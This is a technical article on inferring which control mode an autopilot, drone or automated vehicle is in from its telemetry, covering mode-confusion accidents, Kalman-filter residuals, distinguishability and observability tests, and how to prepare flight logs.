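# Inferring what an autonomous system is doing from its telemetry

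## What a behavioural mode is and how it shows in telemetry

Mode inference means working out which set of control rules an automatic system is following from measurements of its behaviour alone. An autopilot holding altitude and an underwater vehicle heading home follow different rules, and they react differently to a gust, a current or a drop in speed. Engineers infer the mode when the system does not report it or when the report is unreliable. The methods came first from control engineering and statistics, and later from machine learning. Much of the early work concerned aircraft.

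The crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on July 6, 2013 is a well-documented case of people misjudging a mode. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to steepen the descent, but the automation began a climb because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the control panel. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers to idle. Pulling the levers back switched the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, to HOLD mode, in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck a seawall short of the runway, and three of its 291 passengers died.

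*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) gives the speeds from the same investigation. At 500 feet the airspeed was 137 knots, exactly the target, so that reading alone could not have distinguished HOLD from a mode that controls speed. Engine speed was a better clue, at 24 percent when a stable approach called for about 56. The airspeed then fell through 130 and 120 knots while the thrust levers stayed at idle. The monitoring pilot pushed them forward at 114 knots, and the stall warning came at 103. An autothrottle in its speed mode would have added power as the speed dropped below the target, but this one added none. The NTSB also found that the autothrottle would have returned to speed mode and kept 137 knots if both flight directors (the displays that give steering guidance) had been off at the same time.

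### Modes and feedback loops

Telemetry is the measurements that a system sends out or records while it runs, such as position, heading and airspeed. A log is the time-stamped record of telemetry and events from one run. The mode is the discrete setting that determines which control rules are active, and so how the system reacts to what it senses. Many systems record the mode in their logs, but this entry, called the recorded mode flag, may be missing, coarse or wrong.

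Most control rules in a vehicle work as feedback loops: the controller measures a quantity, subtracts it from a target and acts to shrink the difference. In altitude hold the quantity is altitude. With a target $h^*$ and a present altitude $h$, a simple controller changes the pitch of the aircraft by

$$u = k\,(h^* - h),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant. If a gust pushes the aircraft 10 m below its target, the difference becomes positive and the nose comes up (in some designs the throttle opens instead, or as well). The aircraft climbs, and the correction fades to zero as it gets back to $h^*$.

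Now suppose the operator has commanded a descent at 2 m/s. The controller compares the vertical speed with −2 m/s and does not use altitude. The aircraft loses 10 m in five seconds, and the controller makes no correction because the sink rate is on target. In altitude hold, the same loss would trigger a climb. Telling modes apart often depends on a disturbance to which they respond differently. In perfectly calm air, holding an altitude and holding a vertical speed of zero produce the same level flight path, and no method of inference can distinguish two modes while they produce the same behaviour.

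Real autopilots add modes that start by themselves. Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), in *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, used extensive simulator flights to map the vertical modes of a modern jetliner. The pilot can select "Hold Altitude", "Vertical Speed" or "Change Level", but a further mode, "Capture", levels the aircraft off at the selected altitude, and the autopilot enters it without being asked when

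$$e + \frac{\dot e\,|\dot e|}{2 N_z g} = 0.$$

Here $e$ is the altitude error, $\dot e$ is its rate of change, $g$ is gravity and $N_z$ is the vertical acceleration during the level-off, as a multiple of $g$. The fraction is the stopping distance $v^2/2a$ applied to vertical motion, so it gives the height the aircraft needs to lose its vertical speed. At a descent of 5 m/s and an $N_z$ of 0.05, the level-off begins about 25 m above the target. A condition that triggers a change from one mode to another is called a guard.

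The same autopilot also shows that one mode name can cover two behaviours. It has one button for vertical speed, but Degani and colleagues had to draw that mode as two. In one version the aircraft levels off at the selected altitude, and in the other it keeps climbing or descending with no altitude limit. Turning the altitude dial to a value the aircraft has already passed switches the autopilot from the first version to the second. A log entry reading "vertical speed" would be correct in both cases but would not show whether the aircraft was going to level off.

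A hybrid system is a model that combines a discrete mode with continuous quantities and gives each mode its own equations of motion. The continuous state $x$ (position, speed, attitude) changes according to $\dot x = f_m(x)$, where the function $f_m$ depends on the mode $m$. The mode jumps when a condition called a guard becomes true. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) presents such a model of a four-rotor drone that searches a laboratory for three objects and carries them to a drop site. Twelve continuous variables describe the motion of the drone's body. A finite-state machine, a list of modes with the permitted jumps between them, determines what the drone does next. Only one mode is active at a time, and each switches on its own selection of control and trajectory modules. One guard, for example, lets the drone leave its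 idle mode only when the battery is full.

### State estimation and the residual

The running example is a small fixed-wing drone that flies at 20 m/s and reports its position, heading and airspeed five times a second, so it covers 4 m between reports. The position comes from satellite navigation and may be a few metres out. The drone does not report its bank angle, its throttle setting or the wind, though each would help to identify the mode.

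State estimation uses noisy measurements and a model to compute quantities that nobody measures directly, along with their uncertainty. The standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. For every new report, the filter makes a prediction, compares it with the report and corrects its estimate. The following example shows one round for a drone flying east in still air, with a single position coordinate.

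Suppose the current estimate is 100 m, with a variance of 4 m² (a typical error of 2 m). The model expects the drone to advance 4 m, so the prediction is 104 m. The model is imperfect too, and the filter adds, say, 1 m² for that, which makes the variance of the prediction 5 m². Then the report arrives and gives 107 m. The difference between the measurement and the prediction, 3 m, is the residual. How far the filter moves towards the measurement depends on how much each side deserves trust. If position reports have a variance of 9 m², the weight on the residual is

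$$K = \frac{5}{5+9} \approx 0.36,$$

and the corrected estimate is 104 + 0.36 × 3, or about 105.1 m. Its variance falls to (1 − 0.36) × 5, or 3.2 m². A filter for the whole drone does the same with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers, and it can estimate the wind or the turn rate along the way, provided the model connects them to something the drone does report.

A navigator wants the corrected position, but the residual is often more useful for mode inference. In the round above, the typical size of a residual is theoretically $\sqrt{5+9}$, or 3.7 m, so 3 m is unremarkable. If the drone begins a circle with a radius of 80 m while the model still assumes straight flight, its heading changes by 14 degrees a second. A straight line drawn from the start of the turn is 2.5 m off after one second and nearly 10 m off after two. The filter's corrections absorb part of that gap, but the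 residuals stop scattering around zero and shift to one side of it. A model that included the turn would keep them small. A natural next step is to run a bank of filters, one for each mode, and see which has the smallest residuals.

If the engineer sets the allowance for model error high, the filter weights every new measurement heavily and follows the turn closely even with the wrong model. The residuals are then smaller and provide less evidence about the mode.

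### Manoeuvre, mode, goal and fault

Residuals that lean to one side show that the drone is turning. A turn is a manoeuvre, which describes the drone's current motion, and knowing the manoeuvre may be enough to avoid a collision in the next ten seconds. The mode is the rule that produces the motion. A left turn can be the start of a circle around a fixed point, a corner in a planned route or the first part of a return home. Watching for longer helps tell these apart. At 20 m/s and a radius of 80 m, a full circle takes 25 seconds, and a drone rounding a corner will have straightened out long before then. Wind also helps identify the mode, because a drone that circles a point keeps correcting to stay centred on it, while one that only holds a constant bank angle drifts downwind in a string of loops.

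The goal is also separate from the mode. Two drones circling different buildings are in the same mode and follow the same rules; only the coordinates of the centre differ. Degani and colleagues likewise treat the jetliner's modes as activities with parameters, such as the target altitude. An observer may be confident of the mode but have only a rough idea of the goal, for instance early in a flight home, when several landing sites lie in the same direction.

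A fault is a change in the vehicle itself. A jammed rudder can also make the drone turn, even while the controller stays in route-following mode and works to correct the turn. Ireland and colleagues model faults and modes separately. When a rotor fails, they set its thrust to zero in the equations of motion, which cuts maximum lift by a quarter. The failure then changes the mode, because the guidance system starts an emergency landing. Someone with only the position log would see the drone descending and might correctly report the landing mode but miss the rotor failure that caused it.

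### Mode confusion

Human-factors researchers studied modes for years with only informal definitions. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) proposed a rigorous definition, in which a mode is a potential future behaviour of the system, ignoring every detail that does not matter for safety. They formalise this using CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact through events. A "failure" in CSP, which does not mean a breakdown, is a pair $(s, X)$, where $s$ is a sequence of events that the system can perform and $X$ is a set of events that it may refuse afterwards. A potential future behaviour is a set of such pairs, so two modes are different only if the system could act differently from now on.

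This is a black-box definition, so it suits an observer of telemetry, who has no access to the controller's variables. It differs slightly from the idea of a mode as an internal setting. If a programmer writes two settings that produce identical behaviour in all circumstances, Bredereke and Lankenau would count them as one mode, even though the software has two. Telemetry could not show which setting was active, but the difference would not matter for safety.

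Mode confusion, informally, occurs when the observed behaviour is "out of sync with the user's mental model". The formal statement compares two processes: the machine as the user perceives it, $P$, and the machine as the user expects it to be, $S$, both reduced to what matters for safety. There is no confusion as long as $P$ refines $S$, meaning that

$$\text{traces}(P) \subseteq \text{traces}(S) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{failures}(P) \subseteq \text{failures}(S),$$

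where the traces are the possible sequences of events. The machine must never do what the user thinks impossible, and must never refuse what the user thinks certain. The two need not be equal. A user who knows that the machine will react within a few seconds, but not exactly when, has an incomplete picture and is not confused.

In one of the paper's examples, a machine has four modes, but its user believes it has three. Given the inputs a, a, a, a, the machine produces x, y, z, x, as the user expects. Given a, b, a, a, it produces x, y, z, z, where the user expects x, y, z, x. The machine and the user's mental model diverge at the second input, but the unexpected output appears only at the fourth. An observer who infers modes from behaviour faces the same delay, and will tend to date a mode change too late unless the method works backwards from the first visible difference.

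Bredereke and Lankenau trace confusion to four causes: wrong knowledge of the system, a wrong idea of which parts matter for safety, a missed observation, and a mistake in reasoning from a correct model. Flight 214 had at least two of them. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle was "always working", as Lacagnina reports, and nobody saw the word HOLD on the display. Bredereke and Lankenau open with the Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992, killing 87 people. The crew meant the "3.3" on the display as a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 1,000 feet per minute, but the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, where it meant 3,300 feet per minute. It was night and the weather was poor, so the pilots could not see the ground. The observable difference between the two modes was the sink rate, which was more than three times what the crew intended.

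### Who needs the inference

In both accidents the cockpit display showed information about the mode, as displays usually do, though often in little detail. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, analysed 103 papers and found that cars and aircraft most often show the mode as a word on a screen. They judged many existing interfaces simple and some outdated, and saw no easy way to add to them without overloading the user.

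Other observers do not even receive the name of the mode. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so an underwater vehicle reports by sound over a slow link, and its operator may receive little more than an occasional depth and position. An engineer who tests a sealed component from a supplier can feed it inputs and record its outputs but cannot read its code. Air traffic surveillance tracks aircraft mainly by position and speed, and a change of mode matters because it alters where an aircraft will be a minute later. *Using Hidden Markov Models to Detect Mode Changes in Aircraft Flight Data* (Neogi and Naseri, 2006) addresses this problem for conflict resolution, which means keeping aircraft apart. A hidden Markov model treats the measurements as produced by a sequence of unobserved states. *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* uses the same kind of model to make a coarser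 distinction between climbing, cruising and approaching to land.

Investigators and airline safety analysts work after the event, with plenty of data and time. Thomas, Kwon and Landry (2015), in *Identifying Mode Confusion in Recorded Aircraft Data*, proposed searching flight records, which airlines already collect, for signs that a crew had misread the automation. Lyu, in *Fight deck human-automation mode confusion detection*, compares two estimates. The first is what the pilot wants, inferred by comparing the target value the pilot has set with the aircraft's current state. The second is the automation's current goal, inferred from the flight data. A mismatch counts as mode confusion. On flight 214, for example, the pilot wanted 137 knots, but the autothrottle was not controlling speed.

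### Early systems

Programs that identify an aircraft's condition from its sensors predate most of this work. *Regime recognition* (Johnson, Molnar and Prince, 1990), a patent, describes a method that divides the range of each sensed quantity into segments, assigns each segment a character and joins the characters into a code for the operating regime.

Trang (1997), in *Automated Safety and Training Avionics for General Aviation Aircraft*, describes a flight mode interpreter for light aircraft, built at Texas A&M University. It used fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the altitude suits a landing" is true to a degree between 0 and 1. The first version used eight quantities to choose among phases such as climbout, cruise and final approach, and its output flickered whenever the aircraft changed phase. Trang's revision kept five (thrust, roll angle, airspeed, altitude and rate of climb)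 and widened the ranges that counted as normal. The flicker almost disappeared, but the program became noticeably slower to recognise the approach phases. He also removed the position of the landing gear, because the program was meant to warn pilots who forgot to lower the wheels, and that mistake would have caused it to infer the wrong phase. Trang's "modes" are phases of flight under a human pilot, so they are closer to manoeuvres than to controller settings.

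The mission segment identifier, from 2000, applied the idea to uncrewed aircraft. It infers which part of a commanded mission the aircraft is flying and passes the answer to a control system designed to reason somewhat as a pilot would. The inference is useful even when an onboard computer holds the mission plan, because the plan contains only what the aircraft should be doing. Neural networks at the lower level process the sensed variables, and a fuzzy rule system at the upper level does the final reasoning. The developers had to invent a way of synthesising training data for the networks, and they added a scheme to reduce the uncertainty of the answer. They examined how sensor noise and ambiguous situations affected the identifier, but only in simulated flights of a concept aircraft. Krishnamurthy and Ward (2000), in *Intelligent systems for autonomous aircraft*, put a similar combination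 of neural networks and fuzzy rules inside the decision-making software of an uncrewed aircraft with short or vertical take-off.

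## Checking whether the signals can separate the modes

No method can distinguish two modes while they produce the same signals, as altitude hold and a vertical speed mode set to zero do in calm air. Neither a longer recording of the same kind nor a better algorithm helps. It therefore makes sense to check whether the available signals can separate the modes before building a system to infer them.

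An engineer who skips this check may never notice that the signals can't separate the modes, because a statistical method returns an answer either way. Suppose a drone spends 90 percent of its flying time holding its heading and 10 percent holding its ground track, and the two modes look identical in the log. A classifier trained on these flights will output "heading hold" every time and reach 90 percent accuracy without having extracted any information about the mode from the log.

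### Heading hold and track hold in a crosswind

A drone's heading is the direction its nose points, and its track is the direction it moves over the ground. The two differ when the wind blows from the side. The drone in the running example flies at 20 m/s. Its autopilot keeps it on a commanded heading in heading hold and on a commanded track in track hold.

In a steady wind, holding a heading and holding a track both produce a straight path at a fixed angle to the drone's nose. If the reports show a heading of 90 degrees and a track of 76, the drone may be holding either one, and every further report will fit both modes as long as the wind stays steady. An observer who knew that the commanded number was 90 could tell that the drone was holding its heading. In still air, knowing that number would not help, because heading and track would both be 90.

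Now let the drone fly east in still air, and let a wind of 5 m/s start to blow from the south. Under heading hold the nose stays where it is and the wind pushes the drone north. The track turns by

$$\arctan(5/20) = 14.0^\circ,$$

and the ground speed rises to $\sqrt{20^2 + 5^2}$, or 20.6 m/s. Under track hold the autopilot turns the nose into the wind until the sideways part of the drone's airspeed cancels the 5 m/s. That takes a heading change of

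$$\arcsin(5/20) = 14.5^\circ,$$

and leaves a ground speed of $\sqrt{20^2 - 5^2}$, or 19.4 m/s. A change in track at constant heading therefore points to heading hold, and a change in heading at constant track points to track hold.

The angles are better evidence than the speeds. If each reported position is off by about 3 m and the errors are independent, a speed computed from two successive reports has a typical error of 21 m/s. Over ten seconds the error falls to 0.4 m/s, which is small enough to tell 20.6 m/s from 19.4 m/s. The sideways drift under heading hold shows up sooner, reaching 10 m after two seconds. Under track hold the nose takes a moment to turn, so the two modes look much the same at the very start of the gust.

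The observer can estimate the wind without a wind sensor by subtracting the drone's velocity through the air from its velocity over the ground, provided the drone is not slipping sideways through the air. The estimate is 5 m/s from the south in both modes, so it shows when the disturbance came but cannot distinguish the modes.

Not every disturbance separates the modes. A 5 m/s headwind would slow the drone to 15 m/s in either mode and leave the heading and track unchanged. A manoeuvre can separate them, as a gust can, if the observer knows something about the command. Suppose the drone is flying in the same steady wind as before, with a heading of 90 and a track of 76, and the operator orders a right turn of 90 degrees. Heading hold turns the nose by 90 degrees. Track hold turns the path by 90 degrees but the nose by only about 79, because the wind now comes from nearly ahead and needs less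 correction.

### The formal conditions

Two modes are distinguishable if they cannot produce the same observable signals under the conditions considered. Lou (2011), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems*, gives an exact test for modes with linear equations. Mode $i$ has a state $x$ that follows $\dot x = A_i x + B_i u$ and produces signals $y = C_i x + G_i u$, where the input $u$ is the same for both modes. The modes are distinguishable if no choice of two starting states and an input makes their signals identical, apart from the trivial case in which everything is zero. This holds if and only if, for every complex number $\lambda$, the matrix

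$$\begin{pmatrix} C_1 & -C_2 & G_1 - G_2 \\ A_1 - \lambda I & 0 & B_1 \\ 0 & A_2 - \lambda I & B_2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has full column rank. In words, no combination of its columns adds up to zero except the one with all weights zero. A value of $\lambda$ at which the rank drops corresponds to a motion proportional to $e^{\lambda t}$ that looks the same in both modes. Lou proved that these exponential motions are the only ones an engineer has to check, because if any input can hide the difference, an exponential one can. The shape of the matrix also gives a quick rule: with more inputs than measured signals it has more columns than rows, and the test fails whatever the numbers are.

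A simplified model of the drone shows how to interpret the result. Let $\psi$ be the heading, $c$ the unknown constant command and $\delta$ the angle the wind causes between heading and track. Heading hold follows $\dot\psi = a(c - \psi)$, where $a$ sets how fast the autopilot corrects, and track hold follows $\dot\psi = a(c - \psi - \delta)$. The signals are the heading $\psi$ and the track $\psi + \delta$. With $c$ included in the state and $\delta$ as the input, the matrix loses rank at exactly two values of $\lambda$. The value $\lambda = 0$ corresponds to steady flight in a steady wind. The value $\lambda = -a$ corresponds to the drone settling onto a new heading in still air, which it does at the same rate in both modes. The wind angle is constant in both of these motions, which is why a gust that changes it makes the modes distinguishable.

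The drone fails this strict standard, as would most real vehicles. De Santis, Di Benedetto and Pola (2008), in *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems*, point out that no system of the kind they study would qualify if the mode had to be recoverable under every input. One reason is that a linear system that starts at zero and receives no input produces zero in every mode. They therefore require only that the observer can recover the mode under some known input. This is possible if and only if, for every pair of modes $i$ and $h$, the products $C_i A_i^k B_i$ and $C_h A_h^k B_h$ differ for at least one $k$ smaller than the combined number of state variables. These products describe how the signals respond to a short push from rest. For the drone's heading, they differ at $k = 0$, where the product is zero under heading hold and $-a$ under track hold.

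De Santis and colleagues also show that if the mode can be identified under one input, it can be identified under almost any input. The exceptions are inputs that make two modes produce the same output. Unfortunately, these include the inputs for steady flight, where vehicles spend much of their time.

A switched system is observable if the signals determine both the mode and the continuous state. For a single mode with $n$ state variables, the standard test stacks the matrices $C, CA, \dots, CA^{n-1}$ and checks that the result has rank $n$. A system can fail this test and still reveal its mode, which is enough for someone who doesn't need the continuous state. Finding the time of a switch is a separate problem. De Santis and colleagues construct a system in which a jump changes only a quantity that never affects the output, so no input reveals when the jump happened.

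### Residuals and noise

The same limit appears in the residuals of a bank of filters, one for each mode. In *State Estimation for Hybrid Systems*, Hwang, Balakrishnan and Tomlin derived the average residual that each filter settles to. It is zero for the true mode and normally nonzero for a wrong one. If the two modes have identical models and their inputs coincide, however, both averages are zero, and the filters cannot identify the mode because their residuals have no steady difference.

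Models can share all their equations and differ only in the input. In Hwang and colleagues' aircraft example, the straight-flight and turn modes have the same matrices but assume different constant accelerations. Their analysis also predicts recognition time from the models' parameters alone. For filters that exchange estimates at every step, it predicted one time step to recognise the start of a turn and two to recognise its end. For filters that run independently, it predicted 7 and 12, and simulations over 100 trials gave 6 and 10. The start of a turn was thus recognised faster than its end, although both changes involve the same two modes. Because of these delays, an observer can miss a mode that the system leaves quickly. A correct answer is guaranteed only if the dwell time, the time the system spends in a mode before leaving it, is long enough for the residuals to settle.

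Noise usually makes modes harder to separate, but it can also help. *Observability Criteria and Estimator Design for Stochastic Linear Hybrid Systems*, also by Hwang, Balakrishnan and Tomlin, gives a minimal example in which a constant quantity $x$ produces readings of $c_1 x$ in one mode and $c_2 x$ in the other. Suppose $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$. Without noise, a steady reading of 10 could mean that $x$ is 10 in the first mode or 5 in the second, and there is no way to tell which. If the modes have different measurement noise, the scatter of the readings distinguishes them. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, about twenty readings are usually enough.

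This works only if the observer knows both noise levels and they stay constant. An autopilot that steers by satellite-derived track may pass some of that signal's jitter on to the heading, so heading jitter could indicate track hold in a steady wind. But turbulence would also make the heading jitter in either mode. A difference in scatter is therefore weaker evidence than a difference in the average path, unless the log contains an independent measure of turbulence.

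### When one more signal is enough

Sometimes the modes differ clearly in a quantity that the observer does not have. An aircraft loses altitude both in a mid-flight descent and on the approach to landing, so a record of altitude and speed may not distinguish the two. The elevator signal, which is the autopilot's output to the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down, might distinguish them, and recording it does not require access to the autopilot's code. *Deep State Inference* (2021) addresses this kind of black-box situation, in which running the software produces only a set of continuous signals.

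Landing gear position would be another clue to an approach, but Trang left it out of his flight mode interpreter because an obvious signal can mislead.

Two sensors may also determine a system's state together when neither can do so alone. In *Switching Observers for Linear Systems*, Sakha and Kamalapurkar (2026) consider this case for a system with two output channels, only one of which is available at a time. Their estimator alternates between the channels, using correction gains computed in advance. Its error may grow while it uses one channel, but under their design conditions the error shrinks to zero over repeated cycles, as long as the time on each channel stays within fixed bounds. An underwater vehicle on a slow acoustic link might use this to send different measurements in alternate messages. The result applies to the continuous state of a system whose equations the observer already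 knows, so it is still necessary to check whether the signals can separate the modes.

### Immediate and eventual observability

An accident investigator can read a whole log before deciding which mode the system was in at any given minute, but a pilot or remote operator needs to know the current mode immediately. Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin define a type of observability for each case in *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*. They model the machine as a set of states with events that move it between them, and each state has an output, such as a word on a display. The system is eventually observable if some finite sequence of events and outputs, of any length, determines the state. It is immediately observable if the current output and either the last or the next event are enough to determine the state.

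Oishi and colleagues give a small example with four states and two events, $a$ and $b$. States 2 and 3 show output A, and states 1 and 4 show output B. If $b$ has just happened and the output is B, the state must be 1, because $b$ never leads to 4. If $a$ has just happened and the output is B, the state may be 1 or 4. In the two histories they compare, the next event differs and resolves the ambiguity. The system is therefore eventually observable but not immediately observable, and an operator would not know the state for one step.

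Immediate observability also requires the output to change whenever the machine changes state without an event that the observer can detect. The jetliner's "Capture" mode starts without any action by the pilot, so a display that kept showing the previous mode name would break this rule.

However, an interface does not have to separate every pair of states. If no sequence of events can make two states produce different outputs, a designer can merge them without changing what the output can show. Oishi and colleagues apply this to five aircraft flying in formation. The full model has 12 states, but the pilot of one aircraft only needs to know his own position relative to the leader. His model needs only six states, and four output messages are enough to identify each state immediately, given the last event. The calculation assumes that outputs and events arrive without error, which noisy telemetry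 does not guarantee.

### Movements that reveal hidden quantities

Which manoeuvre is worth waiting for depends on the sensors. In *Discovering and exploiting active sensing motifs for estimation*, Cellini, Boyacıoğlu and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding such manoeuvres, called BOUNDS, which uses a simulated or recorded flight and a model of the vehicle. It shifts one quantity at the start of the flight, such as the wind direction, slightly up and then down, keeps the control inputs the same and calculates how much the later measurements change. If they hardly change, they contain little information about that quantity. Combining these sensitivities with the sensor noise gives the smallest error variance that an unbiased estimator could achieve, assuming an otherwise exact model. Repeating the calculation in short windows shows when in the flight each quantity becomes measurable.

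Cellini and colleagues applied this to a model quadcopter flying in a constant wind, with windows of half a second:

| Sensors | Movement needed | What becomes measurable |
|---|---|---|
| Heading, direction of travel, airflow angle | Change of heading | Wind direction |
| The same, plus airflow speed | Change of heading, or a turn with the nose kept in one direction | Wind direction, ground speed |
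| The same, plus optic flow (how fast the ground passes below, divided by height) | Either of those, or speeding up and slowing down | Wind direction, ground speed, altitude |
| The three angles, airflow speed and measured ground speed | None | Wind direction, ground speed |
| Optic flow and accelerometer, without an airflow sensor | Speeding up and slowing down, or a turn with the nose kept in one direction | Ground speed, altitude |

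Wind direction can't be usefully estimated from angles alone during straight flight, but even a small turn through the upwind direction is enough. If ground speed is also measured, no manoeuvre is needed. With only optic flow and an accelerometer, none of the movements tested revealed the wind direction. These limits also apply to learned estimators. Cellini and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate wind direction from the three angles, and it was accurate only during heading changes, as the analysis had predicted.

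BOUNDS measures continuous quantities, but a mode is discrete and cannot be changed by a small amount. An engineer can still apply the idea by switching the simulated vehicle to another mode and recording how the measurements change. An observer who only receives telemetry cannot command a turn that would help distinguish the modes, but can still work out which stretches of a log are worth examining.

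### A procedure for checking mode pairs

The rank tests need linear equations for every mode, but an engineer who has only a simulator can still do a practical check. The engineer first lists every pair of modes; ten modes make 45 pairs. For each pair, the engineer simulates one mode under the conditions the real vehicle will meet, including wind and ordinary manoeuvres. The engineer then simulates the other mode and adjusts everything the observer does not know, such as the command and the starting state, until its signals match those of the first as closely as possible.

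Without that adjustment, the modes seem easier to separate than they are. In the steady wind described above, a heading hold at 90 degrees is easy to tell from a track hold at 120 degrees but looks identical to a track hold at 76. A simulator without wind causes the opposite error, because it makes heading hold and track hold seem impossible to tell apart.

Next, compare the remaining difference with the noise. For one signal with measurement error $\sigma$, add up the squared differences over all reports:

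$$D^2 = \sum_t \frac{\bigl(y_1(t) - y_2(t)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

When there are several signals, their sums are added together. If the errors are independent and normally distributed and the two modes are equally common, the best possible method is wrong 16 percent of the time at $D = 2$ and 2.3 percent of the time at $D = 4$. In the crosswind example, steady flight gives a $D$ of zero, however long it lasts. But if the compass is off by 2 degrees, two heading reports, one from before the wind and one from after the nose has turned, give a $D$ of about 5, even against the heading hold that best fits them.

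Where $D$ is too small, adding a signal to the telemetry is the most direct remedy if the vehicle is still in design or already measures something it does not transmit. The simulation shows in advance whether the new signal would justify its bandwidth. Otherwise, the observer can wait for a disturbance and report "heading hold or track hold" until one arrives. An operator who controls the vehicle can order a manoeuvre instead of waiting.

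Merging two modes under one name makes sense if they would behave the same in all realistic conditions. Under Bredereke and Lankenau's definition, two settings that never behave differently are already one mode. It would be a mistake to merge heading hold and track hold permanently, because in a crosswind track hold keeps the drone on its line while heading hold lets it drift.

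## Preparing the log and writing rules for simple cases

Signals that can separate two modes in theory may not separate them in a particular log, because entries are missing or the clocks are out of sync. So an engineer should start by finding out what the log contains and how often it was sampled.

Many small drones run one of two open-source autopilots, PX4 or ArduPilot. PX4 can log any message its internal modules exchange, and the user can limit the rate of each kind of message separately. According to PX4's *Logging*, recording runs by default only from when the operator arms the vehicle until it is disarmed. Most of the memory cards the developers tested pause several times a minute for several hundred milliseconds, and the log loses entries if the buffer fills during a pause. ArduPilot's *Downloading and Analyzing Data Logs in Mission Planner* gives normal logging rates of 50 Hz for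 planes, 300 Hz for ground rovers and for planes with extra lift rotors, and 400 Hz for copters. ArduPilot also logs how many entries it missed.

Larger aircraft broadcast their state by radio through a system called ADS-B, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the reports. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and colleagues, 2026) collected 21.5 million of them over the San Francisco Bay Area in 12 days. Each report contains the aircraft's identity, position, barometric altitude, ground speed, track and vertical rate, but no autopilot mode, heading or airspeed. The reports arrive irregularly, on average 3.0 seconds apart. ADS-B archives can also miss entire flights. *Aerodrome Movement Monitoring Using ADS-B Data* (Fustagueras and Waltert) compared one archive with the records of a small Swiss airfield and found no data for 202 of 648 flights.

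### When to trust the recorded mode flag

A mode flag that the controller writes at the moment it switches is usually good evidence of the active mode. ArduPilot keeps logging mode changes even when an operator uses a transmitter switch to pause the continuous sensor messages, so a log may contain a complete list of modes for a period with no motion data.

Errors often come from decoding. Both autopilots send live telemetry in the MAVLink format, whose regular "heartbeat" message contains MAVLink's general mode bits and a mode number whose meaning depends on the autopilot. For ArduPilot, MAVLink has separate lists of these numbers for planes and copters. For example, 7 means "Cruise" on a plane and "Circle" on a copter. MAVLink's *Dialect* page for ArduPilot warns that the documentation may not match the autopilot's software exactly, so the safest source for the list is the software version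 used on the flight.

Some flags are themselves inferred. *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* uses flight-recorder data from a regional jet, in which a maintenance system had labelled the flight phases. About 8 percent of the flights had at least one implausible transition, such as a jump from climb straight to approach. A simple program can find such errors. In *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS*, Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues (2018) listed the mode changes that a research drone's mission software allows, and their monitor reported any others. They also set a 20-second limit on the landing mode, after which the drone should be on the ground.

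A flag may be correct but too coarse. The jetliner's "vertical speed" entry covered two behaviours, and no check on the sequence of modes would have revealed that.

### What automated cars must record

UN Regulation 157, published by the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers cars with automated lane keeping. It requires a recorder that makes an entry whenever the system starts, stops or asks the driver to take over. Entries for stops and takeover requests include the reason, such as a steering override or a system failure. The recorder also logs emergency manoeuvres, collisions and severe failures, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was running. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a vehicle regulation website, the recorder's main purpose is to establish when the automated system was in control.

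The required data do not include speed, position or steering angle, so an investigator needs another source for the car's motion. Matching that source to the log is difficult because the time stamps may be off by a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels 28 m in that time. An ordinary lane change may not appear at all, because the recorder has to keep the start and end of a lane change only if a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or one of a few other events follows within 30 seconds.

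In June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation has an annex on recorders, and a proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would require camera images for the 7 seconds before and after a triggering event.

### Clocks, sampling and gaps

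Preparing a log starts with putting all signals on one clock. ArduPilot counts microseconds since start-up, and its *Onboard Message Log Messages* lists both the time the sensor took an accelerometer sample and the time the entry was logged. The sample time is the one to use. To combine this log with a record that uses calendar time, an engineer can shift one record until a sharp turn that appears in both lines up. Repeating this with a turn near the end of the flight shows whether one clock runs faster.

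When the drone in the running example circles, a heading that is only half a second late is wrong by 7 degrees throughout the turn, which produces a false wind of 2.5 m/s in the calculation below.

The next step is to align the signals to common timestamps. On the drones that Adolf and colleagues monitored, the magnetometer ran at 10 Hz, satellite positioning at 20 Hz and the inertial sensors at 100 Hz. Linear interpolation works for position and speed, but the mode flag should keep its last recorded value until the next one arrives. Interpolating halfway between mode 0 and mode 16 would give mode 8, which the vehicle was never in.

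A fixed time step is usually the best choice. *Hidden Markov Models and Flight Phase Identification* instead resamples each flight to 1,000 points, so the points are 1.8 seconds apart in a 30-minute flight and nearly 11 seconds apart in a three-hour one. Take-off got only 6 points on average.

Short gaps can be interpolated, but long ones should stay marked as gaps. If the link fails for exactly one 25-second lap while the drone circles, the positions before and after the gap are the same. Interpolation would then show the drone hovering for 25 seconds, which a fixed-wing aircraft can't do. Petit and colleagues split a flight wherever reports were more than 120 seconds apart. That limit suits airliners, but a drone that changes mode every half minute needs a much lower one.

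Position jumps also need a check. Adolf and colleagues raised an alarm when the distance between successive positions exceeded the distance expected from the measured speed by more than 1 m. Their positions came from a navigation filter at 50 Hz. The running example's raw positions have errors of about 3 m, so a 1 m limit would cause constant false alarms.

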